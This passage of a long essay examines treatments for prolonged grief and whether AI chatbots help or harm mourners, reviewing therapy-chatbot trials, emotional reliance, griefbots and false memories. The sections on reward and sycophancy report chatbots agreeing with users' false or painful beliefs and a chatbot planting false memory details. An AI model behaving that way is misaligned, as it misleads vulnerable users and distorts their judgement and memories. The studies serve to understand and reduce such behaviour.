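However, De Lang and colleagues write that no more than half of patients improve by a clinically relevant amount. The figure in Shear's trial was higher, at 82.5%, but her clinicians could rate patients as much improved who still had marked symptoms, if they had been very severe at the start. Bryant and colleagues estimate that 15% to 25% of patients decline grief-focused therapy and that 17% to 50% may not respond, according to Psychiatric News' *CBT More Effective Than Mindfulness for Prolonged Grief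 Symptoms Over Time* (2024). Meeting in a group may make therapy easier to provide. Komischke, Boelen and colleagues (2026), in *Group Vs Individual Grief-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Older Adults*, found that group therapy worked about as well as individual sessions, with dropout rates of 23% and 19%.

### Drugs aimed at grief itself

Gang and colleagues think antidepressants are the wrong kind of drug for prolonged grief because it is more like addiction than depression. They argue that memories of the dead person are rewarding, and that mourners crave that person as others crave alcohol. They cite brain scans showing more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and addiction, in people with prolonged grief. Naltrexone, which doctors already prescribe for alcohol dependence, might therefore reduce yearning by blocking some of that reward.

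One trial of naltrexone for prolonged grief disorder was meant to give 48 people either the drug or a placebo every day for eight weeks, but it reportedly closed with only 9 participants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder (NPGD)* lists a second trial, at Texas Tech University, which was also meant to enroll 48 people and stopped after 7. Both trials were too small to show whether the drug works, and their closure is not evidence that it fails.

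The addiction theory doesn't fit easily with the success of grief therapy. If memories of the dead person strengthened the craving, we might expect patients to get worse when they work with photographs of the person and imagine conversations with them, but these patients tend to improve. A defender of the theory could answer that patients learn from these exercises that the person will not come back, which weakens the craving.

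A more serious worry is that naltrexone might also weaken a mourner's ties to living people. Gang and colleagues report that it reduces feelings of social connection, especially to the people one is closest to. They count this in the drug's favour, because a mourner who feels less attached to the dead person may miss him less. But the drug can't target only that attachment, and a widow who takes it might also feel less close to her sister. Smith and colleagues cite a study of families bereaved by COVID-19 in which feeling cut off from other people strongly predicted prolonged grief, so weakening her other ties could make her grief harder to recover from. Gang and colleagues planned to measure how close participants felt to both the living and the dead, but unfortunately the trial was too small to show whether the drug affected either.

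### Offering help to everyone

Even if therapy helps people with prolonged grief disorder, there is little sign that offering counselling to everyone who loses someone makes ordinary grief pass faster. *Grief interventions for people bereaved by suicide* describes an eight-week group programme whose participants' grief fell more than that of a comparison group, but the researchers did not assign people at random or adjust for initial differences between the groups. A sounder, randomized trial found no effect. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which simply attending a group that welcomed talk about grief did not reduce people's grief.

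*The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions* covers 33 reviews and concludes that programmes for bereaved people are generally helpful. But this overall conclusion can hide a difference in benefit between people with severe grief, who have a lot of room to improve, and people who would have recovered without treatment.

*Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026), the largest recent review, has the same difficulty. It examined 169 randomized trials and found moderately strong evidence for individual psychotherapy. *Psychotherapy identified as most effective treatment for grief* (Wong and Dowling, 2026) puts the average benefit at about 11 points on a grief scale from 0 to 76. Groups led by experts seemed to reduce depression but had no clear effect on grief disorder. There was too little evidence to judge self-help, probably the closest thing in the review to an exercise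 with a chatbot. One psychiatrist who commented on the review objected that it does not separate normal from pathological grief, and asked why anyone should treat normal grief at all.

### A thousand mourners

Suppose that 1,000 people lose someone to illness or old age, and that 100 of them will develop prolonged grief disorder. If an assistant sends all 1,000 to a 16-session therapy like Shear's, they will need 16,000 sessions. Of these, 14,400 will go to people who would never have developed the disorder, and who will also have learned, at a vulnerable time, to see their grief as something to be treated.

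If the assistant instead tells everyone that grief passes with time, it will be wrong about 100 of the 1,000 people. Perhaps 20 of those 100 would have declined therapy. If the other 80 did as well as the people in Shear's trial, therapy would have helped about 22 more of them than regular visits from a supportive clinician would have. The difference could be larger when therapy is compared with no help at all.

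So the assistant should try to tell the two groups apart, which gets easier with time. For example, a questionnaire given a year after the death might correctly flag 80% of people with the disorder and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. These percentages are invented because, as the National Coalition for Hospice and Palliative Care reports in *AHRQ*, a US government review found too little evidence on how accurate grief screening is. The share of flagged people who have the disorder depends heavily on how common it is.

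| Deaths, with assumed rate of disorder | People with disorder per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 4% | 40 | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| Natural, 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Violent, 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

After a natural death, most of the people the questionnaire flags do not have the disorder. After a violent death, nearly all of them do if the prevalence is 50%, which is the top of the range that Berglund and colleagues report. An assistant should therefore be more concerned by the same answers from someone whose son was murdered than from someone whose father died in his sleep at ninety. People who ask a chatbot to make their grief stop are also probably more likely than other mourners to have the disorder, and the assistant should take that into account.

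Many people also need some help but not therapy for a disorder. *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support* (Finucane, Canny and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60% of bereaved people manage with only their family and friends, while about 40% need more support. That would be 400 of the 1,000 mourners, four times as many as have the disorder. Some may need a few conversations with a counsellor, and others may need help with the funeral bills.

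### The widow at three weeks and at eighteen months

The woman in case A lost her husband three weeks ago, which is too recent for a diagnosis. An assistant can tell her that grief as painful as hers usually eases, without promising that hers will or saying when. It has no good reason to send her to grief therapy or lead her through the moment of his death, especially since early debriefing after trauma has had poor results.

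She may still need help soon. If she thinks about killing herself, she should talk to someone immediately, and if she stops coping from day to day, she should see a doctor. Depression can follow a death, and doctors don't have to wait a year to diagnose it. Early treatment may also help people whose symptoms are already severe. Berglund and colleagues mention a trial of an unguided online course for people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic. Symptoms fell during the trial, which included some people bereaved less than six months earlier.

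Better sleep is a sensible place to start. De Lang and colleagues describe research in which changes in people's insomnia predicted changes in their grief six months later. This suggests, but does not prove, that poor sleep prolongs grief. They plan to treat insomnia in 20 people with prolonged grief disorder and expect to report in October 2027. The treatment includes going to bed only when sleepy, getting up if still awake after half an hour, and rising at the same time every day. An assistant could suggest these habits to the widow now, since they might leave her less tired even if they did nothing for her grief.

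Suppose she returns after eighteen months and again asks the assistant to make her grief stop. She may be back at work and seeing friends, but still cry on Sundays and miss her husband every day. In that case she probably doesn't have a disorder, because the grief isn't impairing her life, and she may mostly want to hear that nothing is wrong with her. She can still see a counsellor if she wants to.

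But she may have given up work, stopped answering her sister's calls and left her husband's coat on the chair where he put it, because she cannot believe he won't need it. If so, the assistant should tell her that she may have prolonged grief disorder and that waiting longer is not her best option. It should suggest an assessment and explain what grief-focused therapy involves, that it will be painful and that it doesn't work for everyone. If she can't face going back over the death, present-centred therapy is a reasonable choice, because Rosner's patients did well with it.

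Her answer to the same question should also change what the assistant does with her phone. Hiding her husband's photographs for a few weeks after the funeral could give her some rest. If they are still hidden after eighteen months because she cannot bear to see his face, the assistant may be helping her avoid reminders she needs to confront, and it could offer to bring one photograph back.

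## Whether AI conversation relieves distress safely

At four in the morning, the widow in case A may want someone to talk to more than she wants an assistant to suggest a bedtime or hide a photograph. Many people now talk to chatbots about their troubles. If that helps only until they close the app, or leads them to lose friends, an aligned assistant should be careful about how much of this comfort it offers.

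### How many people ask, and for what

One in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 people. Among adults under 30, the figure is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* reports that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about mental health, which would include looking up the side effects of an antidepressant. Young adults use chatbots for support the most, but in a June 2026 Pew survey, 49% of adults under 30 said that chatbots hurt people who turn to them because they are lonely.

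Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. It classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning that the user wanted coaching, counselling, company, romantic roleplay or advice about other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. People asked about careers, relationships, anxiety, stress at work and persistent loneliness, and in some very long conversations they worked through traumatic events. Conversations that began as counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship.

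The 2.9% is a share of conversations, so it can be low even if many people sometimes ask for support. If a woman asks Claude about spreadsheets in 33 conversations and about her grief in one, 2.9% of her conversations are affective.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This new category included questions about money and law, so the figure doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled in a year. Neither study had a category for grief, so neither shows how many users were in mourning.

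### Reappraisals written by a machine

Language models seem to be good at reappraisal. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* describes four studies with 3,740 participants. In the first, trained people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, suggested new ways to see invented situations, and independent raters preferred GPT-4's suggestions. Incentives made people spend longer on the task, but raters still preferred GPT-4's suggestions. Raters who knew that a suggestion came from an AI rated it lower, but still rated GPT-4 above the humans. GPT-4 also did better than the humans when participants described their own troubles in a live conversation.

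The studies judged a reappraisal by how well it reduced the emotion, so a false one could score highly. An example would be telling the driver in case C that the cyclist came out of nowhere.

Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied how people experience an AI's reinterpretation of their own story. They asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience, then showed them a version that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rewritten to be more constructive. Most felt less negative emotion after reading it, but the new version also felt less authentic and less like their own work. It tended to fit the person they hoped to be more closely than the person they were.

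Philosophers who disagree about authenticity would also disagree about this result. DeGrazia could accept a story that fits who someone hopes to become, if it is honest. Erler would worry more that the story hides how the person actually responds. All of them could at least prefer that people rewrite their stories themselves.

Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, tested a chatbot designed to help people reinterpret a stressful event. It led 100 employees of a technology company through 11 questions, such as which thought troubled them most and whether the event justified such strong feelings. It was instructed to leave the new interpretation to them. Their stress fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale, which is a small change. The study had no comparison group, so writing the same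 answers on paper might have helped as much.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Trials with comparison groups give better evidence. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports on Therabot, a chatbot built from dialogues written by experts in cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a single conversation with a chatbot that questions people's beliefs about a failed relationship. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools earlier trials.

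| Study | Participants | Comparison | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | Waiting list | Four weeks with daily prompts, then four weeks of free use | Symptoms fell more than on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks |
| Menzel and colleagues | 254 adults who had been through a breakup | Questionnaires only | One conversation of about 20 minutes | 0.70 standard deviations after a week, 0.26 after about five weeks |
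| Pooled trials, depression | 1,301 people in ten studies | Various control groups | Varied | 0.40 standard deviations at the end of treatment |
| Pooled trials, anxiety | 1,161 people in eight studies | Various control groups | Varied | No significant effect |

An effect of 0.40 means a typical chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the comparison group. The lack of an effect on anxiety is discouraging for the survivor in case B, since constant alarm is a large part of PTSD.

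Therabot's results are encouraging, but they compare it only with a waiting list. Menzel and colleagues cite a 39% fall in depression symptoms among its users over four weeks. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, and some may have come from spending an average of six hours writing to a chatbot that replied kindly. The placebo group in Shear's grief trial also did well with little more than regular visits from a supportive clinician, so a chatbot that gave only sympathetic replies would be a fairer comparison.

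Staff also monitored Therabot's users. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after it replied inappropriately, for example by giving medical advice. If about half of the 210 participants used Therabot during the trial, staff stepped in over safety about once for every seven users. The widow's assistant has no such staff, so she would lack this safeguard.

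### A month's recovery in a week

The breakup trial comes closest to the widow's request, because its participants wanted to stop hurting over someone they had lost. The chatbot asked what had happened, looked for a harsh belief such as "I'm not good enough", went through the evidence for and against it, and helped the user consider other explanations. A model told to comfort and challenge at the same time tends only to comfort, so Menzel and colleagues ran the chatbot's model twice at each turn, once to write the reply and once to check whether the conversation had challenged the belief yet.

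After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who used the chatbot and by 3.7 among those who only answered questionnaires. After about five weeks, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, respectively. The benefit shrank because the comparison group kept recovering. A third of the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up, and if those who disliked the conversation were more likely to leave, the true effect is smaller than the measured one.

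Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have helped people recover faster without changing how much they eventually recovered. Its users had an average distress score of 26.6 after one week, while the comparison group still averaged 29.0 after five weeks. This is a modest version of Menand's stronger pill, though it may not deprive people of the self-knowledge that Cholbi values. The chatbot's users were more likely than the comparison group to report a sudden insight, and those who did improved more. Insight statistically accounted for about a third of the benefit.

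These insights were not necessarily true. One participant concluded that they had done their best and that someone they trusted had failed them. This may be right, but the chatbot had only the participant's account, and the former partner might give a different one.

A breakup also differs from a death. On average, the participants had separated almost 18 months earlier, and 42% were still in touch with their former partner. Neither this trial nor the Therabot trial measured grief after a death or symptoms of PTSD. Menzel and colleagues mention a trial in which an app for bereaved parents, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, had only small effects on grief and PTSD symptoms. They also cite a study of 12 digital single-session treatments for depression. Nearly all brought immediate relief, but only two still had an effect four weeks later.

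### Loneliness and reliance

Emotional reliance means depending on an AI for comfort in a way that displaces other people or harms the user's life. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening is not reliant in this sense if she also sees her friends and sleeps well.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to finish the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT. The randomly assigned conditions had mixed effects. Compared with freely chosen topics, personal conversations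 slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) uses data from a month-long OpenAI study, probably the same one, to examine whom people turn to for comfort. At the start, participants preferred people to AI. After a month of routine conversation, their preferences had moved towards AI, even though nobody had told the chatbot to offer emotional support. This could be the beginning of reliance, or a sensible response to finding a chatbot somewhat useful when other people are unavailable.

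A smaller trial did include a comparison group that did not chat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes how 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to their loneliness or their relationships. That is reassuring about harm, though three weeks may be too short for friendships to suffer. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes another experiment, in which daily contact with a stranger helped more with loneliness than daily contact with a supportive chatbot.

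Longer use may be worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, and that less contact with other people helps explain the link. This is a correlation, and people whose friendships are already fading may be more likely to keep talking to a companion. Together, the studies suggest that a few weeks of ordinary use does most people little harm, but they provide much less evidence about the effects on, say, a widow who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night for a year.

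*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) shows how reliance can build up in individual conversations. Users described a problem, received support and came back with the next one. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". This person used the chatbot partly out of loneliness, and using it reminded them of that loneliness. Another user's AI companion wrote that it was painful to see the user remain stuck. A message like that is a bad way to comfort a mourner, because she may feel she has to recover for the chatbot's sake.

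### When comfort earns the reward

Training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies can also reward false comfort. Suppose the driver asks whether the collision was his fault. One reply is that nobody could have stopped in time. Another is that he was careless, but that this doesn't make him a murderer and he could still write to the family. If most raters prefer the first reply, training will make replies like it more common. Raters judge the replies within a minute or so, but if the first reply leads him never to apologise, that will only become clear months after the rating is done.

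Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful to them. This can include agreeing with a painful belief. A widow who is convinced that she should have noticed her husband's tumour may feel understood by a chatbot that agrees with her, but feel worse afterwards.

Users' own ratings can be unreliable when a conversation risks harming them. The Decoder's *Daddy master guru Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency* describes Anthropic's research on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. Anthropic found that the help was productive in the vast majority of cases, but that users at first gave positive ratings to conversations that could leave them with less control over their own judgement or decisions.

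Anthropic had another Claude model judge whether Claude was sycophantic in the conversations about personal guidance. It was in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Mourners are likely to raise both subjects. The widow might ask whether her husband knew she loved him, or whether he still exists somewhere. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user argued with it, twice the rate in the others. So if the driver keeps insisting that the cyclist swerved, Claude may eventually agree with him.

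Developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, on invented conversations about relationships in which users pushed for agreement. In a difficult test on relationship conversations, its rate of sycophancy was half that of the previous version. The company also changed other things between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole drop.

But warmth seems to make models less likely to correct a conversation that has gone wrong. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave its Claude 4.5 models the first part of old conversations, some of which may have been sycophantic, and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so in 10% of cases and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, so a model that didn't change course hadn't necessarily failed. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which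 people sometimes found excessive, and had deliberately reduced this tendency in Opus. A woman widowed three weeks ago would probably prefer Opus, and it might be the better choice for her on most nights.

A good mood at the end of a conversation does not show whether the chatbot helped. In the 2025 study, Anthropic found that people's messages became slightly more positive as they talked, and that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the researchers compared the first three messages with the last three, and the most common result was no change. They told the scoring model to consider only tone, so a message about feeling at peace with the thought of death would count as positive. A driver who felt better after coming to believe a comforting lie would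 also have counted as an improvement.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Some people became attached to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Critics had called one version of it too agreeable. When OpenAI first tried to withdraw the model in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI then announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026.

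Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users begged OpenAI's chief executive to keep GPT-4o, and sent thousands of messages about it during a podcast on which he was a guest. Some tried to build their own copies. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Users complained that the newer models were colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged this kind of relationship. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a close friend, because they were losing support they relied on.

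OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. The protests are therefore weak evidence about the typical user. They also don't prove that the attachment harmed anyone, since people protest the loss of harmless things too, such as a library. But they suggest that a company may face a backlash if it makes its chatbot less agreeable, because the users who most enjoyed the agreement will object the loudest.

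Losing an AI companion can also cause grief. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined Reddit posts by people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. People who grieved strongly tended to see the companion as very human. Those who thought the change was reversible kept trying to fix it, and GPT-4o's users had some reason to hope it was after August 2025. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed more at peace, but not always. One married man deleted an app in which he played a prince with a loyal knight, because he was spending more and more time on it. He knew the knight was only code, but he still felt broken.

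A widow who gets through her first year of grief with the help of one chatbot could face a similar loss when its developer replaces it. Friends also die or move away, but usually not all at once, whereas a company can change a chatbot's character overnight.

### Friends, and people who have none

Critics of AI comfort worry that it will take the place of friends. A widow who gets instant replies from a chatbot might not ring her sister, who then assumes she is coping and calls less often. After six months and hundreds of soothing conversations, the widow could have fewer people to eat with. This could also prolong her grief, since mourners who feel cut off from other people seem to be at greater risk of prolonged grief disorder.

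Her sister can also help her mourn in a way a chatbot cannot, because she knew the husband. She may remember that he was funnier before he fell ill, or that the marriage was harder than the widow now says. The chatbot has only the widow's account. If grief is partly a way of working out what a relationship meant, as Cholbi thinks, the widow will do that better with someone who can disagree with her about him.

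Comfort could also come too quickly. If a chatbot calms a widow within five minutes every time she misses her husband, she may never open the photograph album. But this depends on what the chatbot writes. Asking what he was like helps her think about him, while always suggesting a breathing exercise may help her avoid thinking about him.

The main reply to the critics is that many people have no friend or relative to call. In the Reddit discussions that Huang and colleagues studied, users often turned to AI because they felt their existing support was insufficient. Anthropic also found that some people told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without a chatbot, these people may have nobody to talk to, and it would be cruel to withhold comfort to protect friendships they don't have.

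Other mourners have friends who have stopped listening. By the fourth month, the widow's friends may be telling her to move on, or changing the subject when she mentions her husband. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI has an advantage here because chatbots, unlike people, don't tire of expressing empathy. People are also often more willing to confide in a machine because they worry less about being judged. That could matter a great deal to the driver, who may not be able to tell anyone he knows how he feels about having killed a man.

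Inzlicht and colleagues see two dangers in AI sympathy. People who get used to an AI's endless patience may become less satisfied with the limited patience of their friends. The widow's sister, who is tired and sometimes says the wrong thing, could begin to seem unkind. Sympathy without judgement can also excuse bad behaviour. If the driver had lied to the police, he might need a friend to lose patience with him.

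Which side is right about a particular mourner depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. If the widow talks to it at four in the morning, she would probably otherwise be lying awake, but at seven in the evening she might otherwise be having supper with her sister. Anthropic acknowledges that conversation records cannot show what people would have done instead, but an assistant can ask the widow whom she has seen this week.

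If a widow knows no one in her town, a chatbot has good reason to let her talk, but it should also help her meet people. In the experiment with strangers, people felt less lonely when another person wrote back, even someone they didn't know. The widow might therefore get more from a weekly bereavement group than from a chatbot, even if the group is awkward at first. The chatbot could help her find a group and keep her company until it meets.

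## How AI can change what a person remembers

When the widow talks to a chatbot for company at night, they will often discuss her husband, and what the chatbot writes can become part of how she remembers him. This can happen without drugs because people partly reconstruct an event each time they recall it, and other people's suggestions can become part of the memory.

### How suggestion gets into a memory

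The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied memory in Cambridge using a Native American story, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett’s studies*. In the story, a young man goes to war beside ghosts, feels nothing when he is hit, and dies after sunrise. People read it twice and later retold it from memory. They tended to drop or change whatever seemed strange. Bartlett concluded that we rebuild the past from what we retain and what we expect. A woman recalling a funeral may clearly remember her brother crying and fill in the rest from what funerals are usually like. If someone mentions rain, she may picture rain, and a year later be unsure whether she saw it or only heard about it.

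*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on suggestion. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and found that viewers' estimates of the cars' speed depended on whether the question used "hit", "contacted" or another verb. Researchers have also led people to falsely remember being lost in a shopping mall as children. This happened with 25% of participants in the original study and 35% in a larger replication.

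In an analysis of eight studies of this kind, 30.4% of the 423 participants formed a false memory, and another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details of the person's own life, the person had to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. A chatbot that has details of the widow's life and asks her to picture a scene creates similar conditions, although the researchers were trying to mislead people and most chatbots are not designed to do that.

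### A chatbot that questions witnesses

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could plant false details in people's memories. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of these was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered in a written survey, some answered a scripted chatbot, and the rest talked to a generative chatbot that asked the same questions but also agreed with each answer and elaborated on it. If someone said there was a camera, the generative chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle.

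| Questioning before the test | False memories at once | False memories after a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, so people who talked to the generative chatbot misremembered just under two of them on average. They were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had not been questioned, and they remained more confident a week later. By then, the gap in false memories between the two groups had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16. The unquestioned group had also become less accurate, perhaps because the first memory test mentioned some of the false details.

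The two chatbots asked identical questions, so the rise from 26.8% to 36.4% seems to come from one chatbot's agreement and elaboration. Chan and colleagues had instructed that chatbot to agree, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary assistant would agree. But ordinary assistants do sometimes agree too readily, as Anthropic found when users argued with Claude. If the survivor in case B prepared her statement with such an assistant and it asked which hand the knife was in, she might later testify to a knife she never saw.

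A chatbot may be able to distort a person's memory without asking outright leading questions. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an American experiment in which a chatbot introduced small errors into its conversations with users. The users formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information.

### Altered pictures and faulty summaries

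Phones can now remove a person from a photograph or turn the photograph into a short video. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) studied what this does to memory. In the study, 200 people had two minutes to look through 24 pictures, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set. One group saw the same pictures again. Another saw the set after an AI tool had altered half of the pictures, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. The third group saw five-second videos made from the original pictures, and the fourth saw five-second videos made from the altered ones. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures.

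People who saw only original pictures made an average of 2.3 errors on the 12 that the researchers had chosen to alter. Those who saw altered pictures made 3.8, and those who saw videos of altered pictures made 4.6. People who saw the videos were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as those who saw only originals.

The researchers had told participants that the second set was "filtered", and the pictures were labeled as enhanced, but participants still made the errors. People can evidently know that a picture has been changed and still misremember the original as including the change.

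Participants had seen these pictures of strangers once, a few minutes earlier, and some may have confused the two sets. The widow's memory of her honeymoon should be much harder to alter, but she might look at an altered photograph hundreds of times over the years. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people who edit their own pictures may eventually forget having done so, but they did not test this. They also suggest that brightening a photograph from a bad time might help someone remember that time more kindly.

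Written summaries can have a similar effect, and can mislead by leaving things out. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for factual summaries of two nearly identical 25-second clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit anyone. When people who had watched the event read a summary with a wrong detail, their memories shifted to match it. The share who recalled the detail accurately fell from 84% to 45%, according to MrComputerScience's *AI Rewrote Your Memory. Got Bugged. Then Promised To Share The Wealth* (2026).

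The driver in case C might dictate a long, honest account of his collision and ask an assistant to shorten it. The short version might leave out that he had looked away from the road. If he reread it before each meeting with his insurer, he could gradually forget the fact that matters most, even though nobody intended that.

### Talking to a simulation of the dead

A griefbot imitates someone who has died, so that person can't correct its mistakes. *Remember You* reports on interviews with 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month. Most had built it themselves on a general-purpose chatbot. They chose what to tell it, and one woman left out family matters that her grandmother would have considered shameful. They also corrected what it said. One daughter told her simulated father that he had never talked to her that way. A man whose simulated uncle forgot things attributed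 this to the uncle's age.

The griefbot kept bringing up events that users had described, which seemed to make their memories of those events more vivid. One woman's memories of her grandmother had been vague until the conversations strengthened them. Users also tended to idealise the dead. The woman who corrected her simulated father said she would gradually forget his sterner side, because she did not want him to "become like that".

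Later, some users began to show the griefbots new photographs and tell them about their lives, so the replies had to go beyond what the dead person had left behind. One woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The griefbot replied that it had been very windy that day, and that the woman, then a girl, had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman could not recall this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the griefbot had made it up.

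She noticed that something was wrong, so she had not formed a false memory. Cases in which users noticed nothing would be more serious, but interviews cannot reveal them. The researchers did not compare anyone's memories with diaries or relatives' accounts, and they recruited participants online, who may have been unusually fond of the technology. The study therefore shows how a griefbot could distort a memory, but not how often this happens.

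Users may not look hard for errors. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, asked 16 people to describe the personality and manner of speaking of someone they had lost. An operator gave the descriptions to GPT-4, lightly edited its replies and pasted them into a chat. Each participant had two conversations of about 20 minutes, one with a chatbot that wrote as the dead person and one with a chatbot that wrote about them, like a family archivist. Participants found the first more immediate but worried about relying on it. Many addressed the archivist as if it were the person they had lost.

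With both versions, participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. This is understandable, since the experiment was short and only two of them had been bereaved within the past year. But GPT-4's only information about the dead was what participants had just provided. If a man asked his simulated grandfather about college, GPT-4 had to make up most of the answer, and he probably wouldn't question it if it felt right.

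### Mnemonic distortion

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward describes the danger of mnemonic distortion in a November 2026 paper, *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*. This distortion occurs when a griefbot's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of our memory of them, as SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains. At worst, these misrepresentations replace the memories we wanted to keep.

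Ward traces the problem to what she calls "boundary conflation". A griefbot may repeat something a man wrote, guess what he would have thought, or make something up, and it presents all three to his widow in the same voice. Ward compares her to someone reading a biography of an author he knows well. Because the parts he recognizes are correct, he also believes the new parts, even though some are invented and unmarked.

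People also tend to overestimate how accurate language models are and to trust a source more when it responds to them, and grief can impair their judgement. Even people who want only comfort from a griefbot can form new beliefs about the person who died. For example, a woman who asks her simulated father about today's news will come away with some belief about what he would have thought of it, whereas she would not get new claims about him from a photograph.

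One reply is that families have always reshaped their memories of the dead. A eulogy leaves out the dead person's drinking, and an aunt tells the story of the proposal so often that people who were not there can picture it. Krueger and Osler point out in *Communing with the dead online* that people have always used some technology to grieve, such as shrines, photographs and saved voicemail. A memory scientist warns in Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?* that our memories of dead relatives can be as unreliable as our memories of our own lives. Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive, and that hearing a brother's version of events or imagining a parent's reaction can change it too.

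This reply is right that nobody has a perfectly accurate memory of the dead to protect. But the aunt's story usually begins with something she saw or heard, and the widow can ask her how she knows. The aunt may also have a brother who remembers the events differently. Telakivi argues that conversational AI differs from older memory aids because it acts as a "quasi-social" partner in shared remembering. If so, this partner did not witness the events, so anything it adds beyond the records it has is a guess. It can also add material much faster than the aunt would.

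A griefbot therefore differs from a family only in degree, but the difference may be large. Ward thinks its size depends on how the griefbot is designed, which seems right. HereAfter AI, a commercial service, lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the dead person's recorded voice. A service that played only genuine recordings would be closer to an album than to the simulated grandmother. A general warning that some replies are invented would help less, judging by how little the labels helped in Pataranutaporn's experiment. Marking each invented sentence might work better, though it could spoil the conversation for users.

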